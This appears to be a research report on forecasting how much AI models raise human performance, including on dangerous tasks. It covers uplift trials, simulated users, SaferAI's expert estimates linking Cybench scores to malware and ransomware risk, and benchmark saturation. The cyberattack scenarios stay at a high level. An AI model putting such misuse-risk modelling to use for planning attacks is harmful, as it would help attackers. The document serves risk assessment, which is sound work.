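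The format also affects how much a better model can achieve. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested single written messages from 24 models. The largest models were barely more persuasive than ones a tenth of their size, and most of their advantage came from writing coherently and staying on topic. Models have more room to persuade in conversations, which were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single message in the 2025 study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than even champion debaters. Coached experts could match it only when the researchers held it to human speed and message length.

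### Simulating the user

If people's conversations account for much of the gap between scores and results, a forecaster could try to imitate the people. In this approach, a language model plays the user and talks to the AI model under test. Chang and colleagues built such a simulated user in five steps:

1. Collect real conversations. The study had 7,336 of them, each with the question, the person's messages, the AI's replies and the person's final answer.
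2. Turn each conversation into training examples. The first example asks for the person's opening message, given only the question. Each later one shows the conversation so far and asks what the person did next, which was either to send another message or to give an answer. A conversation with three messages from the person therefore yields four examples.
3. Train a language model, in this case GPT-4o, on these examples, so that it learns to ask questions and make mistakes as real people do.
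4. Give the simulated user a new question and let it talk to the AI model under test until it chooses an answer.
5. Repeat this ten times for each question. The share of correct answers is the forecast of how accurate real people would be.

The third step makes the biggest difference. One question is which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not round to 500. An untrained simulated user would probably copy the whole question and accept the answer, while a real person might type "what does 547 round to?" and then have to work out the rest.

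The researchers trained the simulated user on 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how well several methods predicted people's accuracy on each question. Errors are in percentage points.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error | Correlation, Llama | Average error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone, answering with one letter | 0.30 | 31 | 0.21 | 40 |
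| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Simulated user, before training | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Simulated user, after training | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

Training raised the correlation by 22 to 26 points, the improvement the researchers emphasise. The fairer comparison is with the simplest reasonable alternative, letting the model answer freely on its own. Compared with that baseline, the simulated user raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.61 to 0.65 for Llama.

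An ordinary regression did about as well as the trained simulator. It predicted people's accuracy with the model from the accuracy of people and the model working separately, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.63 for the two ways of running the study. The researchers don't report testing the regression on held-out questions, so these figures may be too high. The regression also needs data from people working alone on each question, which the simulator does not.

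The test also doesn't cover the case that matters most to a developer, which is forecasting uplift from a new model. The simulated user hadn't seen the test questions, but it had learned from conversations with both of the AI models in the test. With a new model, it would have to predict how people would talk to an AI that none of them had used. Training it on conversations with earlier models and testing it on a later one would show how well it can do that.

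Simulated users without this training have matched real people poorly. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. Although GPT-4o was told that it had no medical knowledge, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. How well the simulated patients did on a scenario was unrelated to how well real people did on it. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients' choices of care were either all right or all wrong, while real people's choices varied.

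*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on customer-service-style tasks and found that more capable language models did not reliably simulate users more realistically. The simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback than people did. *SimulatorArena* (2025) proposes checking whether a simulated user's messages resemble real ones and whether it leads to similar ratings of the AI. A safety team would also need to check task success, since a simulated user can sound like a novice and still know far more biology than one.

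*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) sets out when simulated results can replace human ones. The simulated result must capture the whole effect of the change being tested, much like Prentice's fourth condition, and its relationship to the human result must be the same in the new setting as in the old. According to the paper, these assumptions are hardest to defend where simulation would be most valuable. Dangerous tasks are an extreme example, because there are few human results to check the assumptions against.

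### What makes the slope steep or flat

The main results look like this side by side:

| Experiment | People | Models | Outcome | Effect of a stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merali, translators | 300 | 13 | Time | 12.3% less per tenfold compute |
| | | | Grade | 0.25 points higher per tenfold compute |
| Merali, other professionals | over 500 | 13 | Time | About 6% less per tenfold compute, not significant |
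| | | | Grade | No clear change |
| Mozannar and colleagues | 243 | 7 | Time | Less at first, then little change |
| Chang and colleagues | 650 | 2 | Accuracy | A 25-point gap shrinks to 5–9 points |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 | 3 | Naming a condition | All models worse than the control group |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 76,977 | 17 | Change of opinion | 1.6 points more per tenfold compute |

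The type of task accounts for some of the differences. Mozannar and colleagues found that AI cut the time for reorganising data by 26% but increased the time for algorithmic puzzles by 11%. The puzzles came from HumanEval, so the models helped least on the kind of task the benchmark measures. In Merali's experiment with professionals, a year of model progress saved 10.7% of the time on analysis and writing. On tasks that also required other software, it saved only 4.8%, which was not statistically significant. The models in that experiment had almost no access to tools, so current models that can operate software themselves might do much better.

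Uplift also depends on the user. Each tenfold increase in computing power saved slower translators 21.1% of their time and faster ones only 4.9%. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found larger gains for people with less education, although people with more education used the AI somewhat better. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) found that skill at getting useful answers from the model, selecting from them and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked that skill gained little or did worse. If trials of different models used different kinds of participants, a regression fitted to those trials could wrongly attribute differences between participants to the models.

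The interface can lower or raise a model's performance. Chang and colleagues found that testing a model with free-form answers, as users would see them, cut the average gap between its score and its users' accuracy from 21 points to 10. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) addresses a related problem, which is that developers usually run benchmarks through a programming interface, while most people use a chatbot. Anyone forecasting uplift should therefore run benchmarks in the same product and with the same settings as the trial.

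The slope also seems to depend on whether users can recognise a good answer. Translators can judge a draft by reading it, and their grades rose as models improved. Members of the public did badly at diagnosis even with models that could nearly always identify the right one, and they can't easily tell which of two diagnoses is correct. This comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in many other ways and programmers' gains seemed to level off even though they could test their code.

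Review time also limits how much time a better model can save. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates this limit for GDPval, a set of professional tasks that take an expert 404 minutes on average to do and 109 minutes to review. If a person reviews every draft, even a model that produces perfect drafts instantly can make the work at most 3.7 times faster (404/109). GPT-5 needs only about 4.5 minutes per draft, so its limit is already 3.56. A faster successor could add almost nothing unless people also spent less time on review.

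### What carries over to dangerous tasks

The numbers themselves don't carry over to dangerous projects. Most tasks took between a few minutes and an hour, while a dangerous project could take months, with many chances to ask again after a failure. Participants worked for small payments, and someone determined to cause harm might try much harder. None of the main experiments involved physical work, and none tested whether people could get past a model's refusals.

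Most of the models are also old. The programming, translation, medical and MMLU experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their results don't show what current models can do. Newer models might ask better questions when a user leaves something out, which would reduce one of the main losses in the medical study and raise uplift even if scores on biology exams stayed the same.

Some of the reasons for those losses probably do apply to novices in biology, who have the same trouble asking questions and judging answers. On a long project, people also have to learn as they go. In the education experiment, people who used the AI heavily did well on the task regardless of how hard they worked, but did much better on a follow-up only if they had also worked hard themselves.

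It is less clear who would gain most from a more capable dangerous model. The translation results suggest that the least skilled would, which is worrying because there are many more novices than experts. But OpenAI's trial of GPT-4 found weak evidence that experts gained more than students. A trial that gave several models to both novices and experts could settle this and would also provide a separate slope for each group.

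For written tasks, these experiments suggest reporting two figures alongside a surrogate's forecast. One is the last measured U, which would have been hard to beat as a forecast of U for the quality of professionals' work. The other is the model-alone score divided by the control group's score, which is roughly the U people would reach by handing in the model's answer unchanged. In Merali's experiment, the two figures for the strongest models would have been about 1.2 and 1.7. The second figure shows how far uplift could rise with the same model if users learned to trust it, though it isn't a strict upper limit, because people sometimes improve on a model's answer.

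## Expert estimates that link benchmark results to harm

There are no trial data to fit a regression surrogate for cyberattacks. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has instead asked experts how much a model with a given benchmark result would help an attacker. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt, a two-hour online workshop.

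### A pilot with five hacking tasks

The workshop used a scenario in which a criminal group attacks a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The scenario has six components:

1. The number of groups that would try this kind of attack.
2. The number of attempts each group makes in a year.
3. The probability that targeted phishing emails get the group into the company's systems.
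4. The probability that the group then develops and installs working malware.
5. The probability that it spreads through the network and steals data or money, or collects a ransom.
6. The economic damage from a successful attack.

The experts estimated only the fourth component. Murray and colleagues chose it because writing malware is closely related to coding, which several benchmarks measure.

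Their benchmark was Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, and models that fail at quicker puzzles rarely solve slower ones. The researchers picked five puzzles, with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked experts how likely the group would be to create malware with help from an AI model if that puzzle were the hardest the model could solve. They told the experts that the probability without a model was 25%, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study. They also asked the experts to assume that the group had got past any safeguards.

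The workshop followed the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read about it and write down a first estimate. They then spent five minutes discussing one another's estimates in small groups, and two and a half minutes revising their own. They did not have to agree, because the researchers averaged the final estimates. The discussion was partly meant to correct misunderstandings, and it seems to have done so at least once, when an expert lowered a first estimate of 75% for the easiest puzzle to 30%.

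SaferAI invited 20 experts and nine took part. Two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two experts who had misread the question, which left five complete sets of answers. The table shows the average final estimates of those five, three of whom were in group A and two in group B:

| Puzzle | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
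| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 26% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

The best models of the time could reliably solve most puzzles that had taken people up to about half an hour. Murray and colleagues conclude that such models would raise the probability of success from 25% to 30–35% (an uplift ratio, U, of 1.2 to 1.4), and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65% (U of 1.6 to 2.6).

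### Why the experts disagreed

The three experts in group A estimated 70%, 70% and 75%, and both experts in group B estimated 38%, so no estimate was close to the final average of 58%. Group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B argued that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of a model.

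Both groups were imagining the same model but disagreed about what solving a puzzle shows, so more facts about the model would not have settled the disagreement. What solving a puzzle shows is also the main thing a regression surrogate has to learn from trials.

The five estimates are also closer to two independent opinions than to five. By the second puzzle, every first estimate in group A was 35% or higher and every one in group B was 30% or lower. This is true whether chance put the more worried experts together or discussion of the first puzzle pulled each group towards its own view.

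Murray and colleagues estimated the probabilities between the five puzzles by fitting a curve with a Bayesian method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. A computer draws thousands of possible curves, and those that fit the experts' estimates well turn up more often. A poor fit matters less where the experts disagreed. The average of these curves gives the line, and their spread gives the band of uncertainty around it. The band was wide for the hardest puzzles, mostly because of the split between the groups. It reflects only disagreement, so if all five experts had made the same mistake, the band would have been narrow around a wrong curve.

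Some features of the workshop may have affected the answers. The puzzles came in order of difficulty, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate with each one. The question did not specify whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once, how well defended the company was, or how long the attackers had. Solving time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Group A's average estimate was lower for the two-hour puzzle than for the 42-minute one, and one of its members explained that the longer puzzle was more tedious but needed less creativity.

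### From one step to a whole attack

SaferAI later extended the approach to whole attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the main ways in which harm could happen.
2. Break each scenario into parts that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, which is the risk if attackers get no real help from AI. This relies on past incidents, published statistics and review by specialists.
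4. Choose an indicator for each part, usually a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each part would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total harm.

The fifth step defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times out of ten, which fixes one fault of the pilot. For each part, experts also give the lowest and highest values they find plausible, and how confident they are that the true value lies between them.

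For cyberattacks, the combined estimate is a product:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 50 groups without AI each make four attempts a year, with a 10% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. With AI, 60 groups each make five attempts a year, with a 15% chance of success and $600,000 of damage per success, so the expected damage is $27 million, or 2.7 times as much. An uplift trial could test only the change in the probability of success. Even with a perfect surrogate for U, experts would still have to estimate the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success.

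Errors multiply in the same way. If an expert overestimates each of the four factors by 50%, their product will be about five times too high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

The sixth step uses a Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty through to the total. The computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times, and the results form a distribution of possible damage. Each run uses only one expert because someone who expects many more attackers may also expect more successful attacks. Mixing factors from different experts would lose this link between estimates and make extreme totals look too rare.

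Wide ranges can affect the average as well as the uncertainty. For quantities such as the number of attackers, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6

An estimate with a best guess of 20 and a range from 10 to 90 has a mean of 30. Narrowing the range to between 15 and 30 lowers the mean to about 21, even though the best guess is still 20.

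### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to spying by the most capable states. For most parts of each scenario, it used either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had offered rewards.

Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. The scenario had ten parts and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a discussion. The researchers approached 43 people, and nine agreed.

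For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of experts. They prompted it with five invented profiles of security specialists, and a human specialist checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, where they had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

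This comparison shows how closely the model's estimates match the experts', but not which estimates are right, because nobody has measured the true values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models available in autumn 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. Expected damage fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and spying by states. The simulated experts thought AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, which lowers the mean as described above. The apparent drop in risk is therefore at least partly a product of the method.

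With the models of that time, the estimated increase was largest for amateur phishing. Yet neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people, and the simulated experts explained their estimates by saying that AI can already write personalised emails. That judgement is probably sensible, but it isn't based on the benchmark scores. A future model could become much better at deception without any change in its Cybench score, and this mapping would not reflect the improvement.

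The human experts made mistakes too. One estimated a factor at a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at every level of difficulty. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* guessed that experts would do better if they skipped the chain of estimates and judged the harm directly from a description of the model's abilities. Murray and colleagues accept part of this argument. Splitting a scenario into smaller parts makes each part easier to judge and shows which one holds attackers back. But experts may each picture a different attack, and then their answers don't combine into a realistic attack.

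The chain's one practical advantage is that a developer can reuse it. Asking experts directly requires a new panel for every model, while a mapping from benchmark scores requires only the new model's scores. This advantage lasts only while the benchmark still distinguishes stronger models from weaker ones.

### Cybench no longer separates the best models

Cybench stopped doing so within about a year of the pilot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of the puzzles in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55–60% by the autumn. *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these later results:

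| Claude model | Cybench puzzles solved at the first attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5 | 89% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Mythos Preview | 100% |

Anthropic could run only 35 of the 40 puzzles, so a few hard ones may be missing, but it considers the benchmark saturated.

According to the pilot's curve, a criminal group with full access to Opus 4.6 would have a 40–65% chance of creating working malware, instead of 25%. The estimate is the same for Mythos Preview and for any later model with a perfect score. This is a serious limitation, because models with similar scores on nearly saturated tests can differ greatly in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that the version of Mythos Preview released to selected organisations in April was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). Many of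 the benchmarks first used to compare the two models hid this difference because they were close to saturation.

The range of 40–65% may also be too low by the experts' own reasoning. They imagined a model whose limit was a five-and-a-half-hour puzzle. A model that solves every puzzle in the benchmark may be able to solve much harder ones, and both groups would probably have given a higher estimate if the researchers had told them this.

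SaferAI could ask experts about a harder benchmark, but the new answers would not automatically continue the old curve. Experts would have to judge how the two sets of tasks compare, and they might disagree about that as much as they did about Cybench.

### Checking experts against results

SaferAI has no measured outcomes to check its estimates against. It did test one reviewer by changing three of twelve baseline probabilities and the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it shows only that a specialist can spot wrong figures about attacks without AI, which is easier than estimating the effect of a model nobody has used yet.

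Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions before cyber uplift studies take place, and they expect this to be one of the clearest tests available. They also describe checking predictions against real attacks. In one of their scenarios, once models can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group would carry out many more attacks that both encrypt and steal a victim's data. Security companies should be able to see an increase of that size, although it would be hard to prove that AI had caused it.

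METR compared forecasts with the result of a trial on ordinary programming work. In early 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Economics specialists expected a cut of 39%, and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had saved them time.

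All three groups were wrong in the same direction, so averaging more forecasts would not have helped. This was only one trial, and the tools have improved since. But experts who misjudge familiar work may be no better at judging criminal projects they have never seen.

For biological risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question much like SaferAI's. Its 2025 study surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

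The experts were clearly wrong about the date, but their estimate of the risk is much harder to check. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, the chance of a decade without such an epidemic would be about 86%, compared with 97% if it were 0.3%. A decade without one would therefore be weak evidence about which figure is closer to the truth. By contrast, researchers can check a forecast of U against a trial result within months.

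### Combining expert estimates with trials

A builder can use expert estimates as a prior, which is a belief about uplift before seeing any trial results. On the logarithmic scale, a simple way to combine the two is:

combined log U = (p/s² + t/v) / (1/s² + 1/v)

Here p is the experts' estimate of log U, with standard deviation s, and t is the trial's result, with variance v. Suppose the experts expect a U of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, and a trial finds a U of 1.2, with a standard error of 0.3 on the same scale. The combined estimate is 1.4, closer to the trial's result because the trial is more precise. As more trials come in, the experts' estimate counts for less.

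Choosing s is difficult. A builder should make it larger than the spread of the experts' answers, because METR's trial shows that experts can agree with one another and be wrong. The builder could base it on how far off experts' predictions of earlier trial results have been.

A single prior is also misleading when experts fall into two camps. For the hardest puzzle in the pilot, it would be centred on a success rate of about 58%, which no participant believed. It is better to keep both views and use a trial to decide between them. A small trial may be enough, because the views are so far apart. Suppose 20 participants use a model like the one the experts imagined on a suitable safe task, and nine succeed. This result is about 20 times as likely if group B's 38% is right than if group A's 72% is right. The comparison would be fair only if the participants had similar skills to the criminals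 in the scenario and 25% of such people could do the task unaided.

Expert estimates can't show that a benchmark predicts uplift. Experts who hear that a model has solved a harder benchmark task will usually raise their estimate, so the curve of estimated harm against benchmark score will slope upwards even if the benchmark has nothing to do with success in real attacks. If a builder uses that slope as the prior for a regression with only one or two trials, the forecast will mostly reflect the experts' assumptions. The builder should also collect the estimates before the trial results come out, because experts who have seen the results will take them into account, and the regression would then count the same evidence twice.

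## Retrospective tests of forecasts across model generations

Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores requires assuming that the scores reflect a model's ability and that people gain more from more capable models. Researchers can test the first assumption with existing data by predicting some benchmark scores from others and checking the predictions, but testing the second requires human trials. If benchmark scores couldn't predict each other, they would be unlikely to predict uplift.

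### Why accuracy is hard to predict

Researchers have long been able to predict how much a language model's next-word prediction will improve with more training compute, but predicting its accuracy on multiple-choice tests has been much harder. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty to the probabilities that models assign to the incorrect answer choices.

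A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Suppose a small model assigns 2% to the right answer and 1% to the most probable wrong answer, so it gets the question right. A larger model assigns them 10% and 12%, so it gets the question wrong even though it is five times as likely to produce the right answer. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

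On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the probability that models assigned to the right answer rose closely with computing power (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. The share was only 40% for the probability relative to the other answer choices, and lower still for accuracy. The models were small and older, so these percentages may not apply to current ones. But uplift trials that count only complete successes lose information in a similar way, because they treat someone who nearly finishes the same as someone who gives up on the first day.

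Averaging over many questions and benchmarks removes some of this noise, which is one reason to combine benchmarks into a capability index.

### How a capability index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI compares it to chess ratings, which can describe both players and puzzles. Each AI model gets one number for its ability, and each benchmark gets one for its difficulty, on the same scale. A third number, the slope, describes how quickly scores on the benchmark rise as models improve:

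score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model's benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as its ability increases. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Much weaker models score close to 0% and much stronger ones score close to 100%, so the benchmark separates only the models in between.

On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 would score 23% and GPT-5 would score 88%. Models with abilities of 4 and 5 would both score above 99%, so a harder benchmark would be needed to distinguish them.

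A computer estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores, with a small penalty on large values, as in ridge regression. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The gaps don't matter much as long as the benchmarks have models in common. If models A and B have scores on an easy test, and B and C have scores on a hard one, the curves link A to C through B.

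Difficulty is hardest to estimate for the newest benchmarks. When every model scores near zero, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how difficult such benchmarks are.

### What the index predicts

To test the curves, the researchers repeatedly left out a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions had an R² of 0.86 and a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Straight lines cut off at 0% and 100% did equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is not important.

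They also used the index to predict METR's time horizon. This is closer to what a surrogate has to do, because the horizon comes from a separate set of tasks. A line fitted to about 60% of the models had an R² of 0.85 on the rest. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software problems, were worse than having no information, although most of METR's tasks are also software work. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but with only about ten models, so luck may explain it.

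These results support using an index rather than any single benchmark. However, both tests split the data at random, and splitting it by date would be a harder test.

The index also fits some developers' models better than others. Claude models did better than their overall ability would suggest on SWE-bench Verified, and worse on a test of recognising places from photographs. Google's models tended to do the reverse. If a developer's models are unusually good at biology, they could therefore produce more uplift than an index would predict.

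*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports larger differences between developers. Across 34 models, each extra point on SWE-bench Verified was associated with about half a point more on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The slope was 1.15 for Google's models alone and 0.23 for DeepSeek's. The evidence for these differences is weak because each developer's slope comes from only about five models and developers reported most of the scores themselves. Five newer models also fell inside the paper's 95% prediction interval, but the interval extends 16 points either way, so almost any plausible score would have fallen inside it.

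An index doesn't solve the problem of having too few trials, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, whose virus-protocol results (U of 1.32 and 1.82) gave the earlier forecast from time horizons, are even closer on Ho and colleagues' scale, at 2.22 and 2.26. A line through the logarithms of those ratios has a slope of 0.32/0.04, or 8 for each unit of ability. For a model level with GPT-5, the forecast is:

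U = 1.82 × e^(8 × 0.39) ≈ 41

That is far above the task's ceiling, because the two models are too close together to give a usable slope. A builder with money for two trials should choose models far apart on the index.

### Six ways to forecast a later model's scores

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran the time-ordered test in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, comparing six ways of forecasting the scores of the best models at a given time.

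Every forecast started from either the computing power used in training or the release date. The one-step methods fitted an S-curve directly from that input to the benchmark score. The two-step methods used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. The measure was either the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

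The researchers sorted 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest groups and predicted the third, and so on. These are the typical errors for the leading models on six benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Method | From computing power | From release date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the benchmark | 11.9 | 12.5 |
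| Through an Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through combined benchmark scores | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used the release date and a combined score. Release date also seemed to be a better predictor than computing power in Merali's experiment with professionals. Each group had few leading models, and some groups covered only two months, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

A safety team with a finished model can run benchmarks on it instead of estimating its ability from its release date. For an uplift surrogate, date-based forecasts are therefore less relevant than Pimpale and colleagues' predictions of one benchmark from a later model's measured ability. The typical error across all models was 6.8 points using combined scores on the other benchmarks, 8.0 points using Elo, and 14.6 points using only the release date. Measuring a new model's ability removed about half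 of the error, at least for predicting other benchmarks.

### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores for January 2026, making one forecast for models in a simple set-up and another for models with the best publicly known tools and prompts. The gap between the two set-ups was already large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their simple set-up and 62% in the best public one.

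They forecast 87% on SWE-bench Verified for the best set-ups. The highest score in Amin's collection, which runs to March 2026, is about 81%. The forecast was respectable for one made a year ahead. Part of the shortfall may be due to errors in the benchmark, which can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

The forecast score on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used, was 66%. Claude Opus 4.5, already available in January 2026, solved 89% of the puzzles that Anthropic could run. If it had failed the five that Anthropic could not run, it would still have solved 78% of the full set.

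The forecast date for reaching 90% on Cybench was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. Opus 4.6 solved every puzzle that Anthropic ran, and it came out on 5 February, two months before the interval began. (If it had failed all five missing puzzles, its score would have been 87.5%, just short of the mark.)

The two forecasts missed in opposite directions, although both used the same predicted Elo ratings. An error in those ratings should have pushed both forecasts in the same direction, so at least one of the curves that converted ability into a score must have been wrong. An uplift surrogate needs a similar curve, from ability to U, but there will be far fewer results to fit it to.

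Pimpale and colleagues had the least data for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, with scores for eight models. They expected AI to match human experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so wide that the forecast could hardly fail.

### Estimating ability from tasks that are too easy

Even when a benchmark is saturated, a model's working may show how able it is. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), published in October, tests whether a judge can estimate a model's ability on hard tasks by reading its correct answers to easy ones. The judge is itself a language model. The method works like this:

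1. Take up to eight models released in one half-year as references, and eight from the next half-year as targets.
2. Call a task easy if the three best reference models all solve it, and hard otherwise.
3. Calculate every model's ability from its results on the hard tasks, using S-curves for individual questions. Hide the targets' abilities.
4. Show the judge an easy task with two correct solutions by different models, and ask which model is more capable. Repeat the comparison with the solutions in the other order.
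5. Use pairs of reference models to find out how the judge's choices relate to real gaps in ability. Then compare each target with the references to estimate its ability.

The last step uses this formula:

ability of new model = ability of old model + (log-odds that the judge prefers the new one) / k

The constant k measures how sensitive the judge is to differences in ability. Suppose the judge picks the better of two reference models three times out of four when they are one unit apart. The log-odds of that are 1.1, so k is 1.1. If the judge prefers a new model to an old one nine times out of ten, the log-odds are 2.2, and the new model is about two units better. The final estimate is a weighted average over many such comparisons.

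The main test covered 16 models released between July 2025 and June 2026. The table shows the average squared error of this method, compared with simply assuming that every new model has the average ability of the older ones:

| Field | Average of older models | Judging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 1.32 | 0.42 |
| Coding | 2.14 | 0.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 1.39 | 0.26 |
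| All four | 1.37 | 0.26 |

An average squared error of 0.26 means a typical estimate was off by about half a unit. The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

The average of the older models is an easy forecast to beat because it ignores progress. A fairer baseline assumes that each new model matches the best older one. A rough calculation from the study's published ability estimates suggests that this baseline would cut the squared error by about 70%, compared with 81% for judging. The calculation is rough because those estimates cover all the tasks, not only the hard ones. So most of the improvement doesn't require a judge, but judging can show which new model is the most capable, which this baseline can't.

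What the judge responds to is not entirely clear. In one published example, two models answered a physics question correctly, and the judge picked the more capable one because it had written out a full derivation, but did not detect a mistake in that derivation. Length alone does not explain the judge's choices, since a regression on simple features such as length and the number of tool calls had an error of 0.86.

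The judge also needs to see the models' reasoning. Without it, the error more than tripled in coding, cybersecurity and science. This could be a problem for outside researchers, since many developers hide their models' reasoning. But even with the reasoning hidden, judging was more accurate on coding tasks than using the average of older models for all six closed models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

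### When the training method changes

In late 2024 and early 2025, developers began releasing reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Judges calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the five early-2025 reasoning models in mathematics by between 2.1 and 3.0 units. For comparison, GPT-4 in 2023 and DeepSeek-V3, the best of the late-2024 models in the study, were about 1.1 units apart. The average squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three ordinary models from early 2025.

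The relationship between a model's written work and its ability seems to have changed. Confusion over the long reasoning does not fully explain the judges' error, because removing that reasoning from the solutions lowered the error only to 3.37, and the drop was not statistically significant. The new models' much greater ability does not fully explain it either, because in the main test the error did not grow as models moved further ahead of the best reference model.

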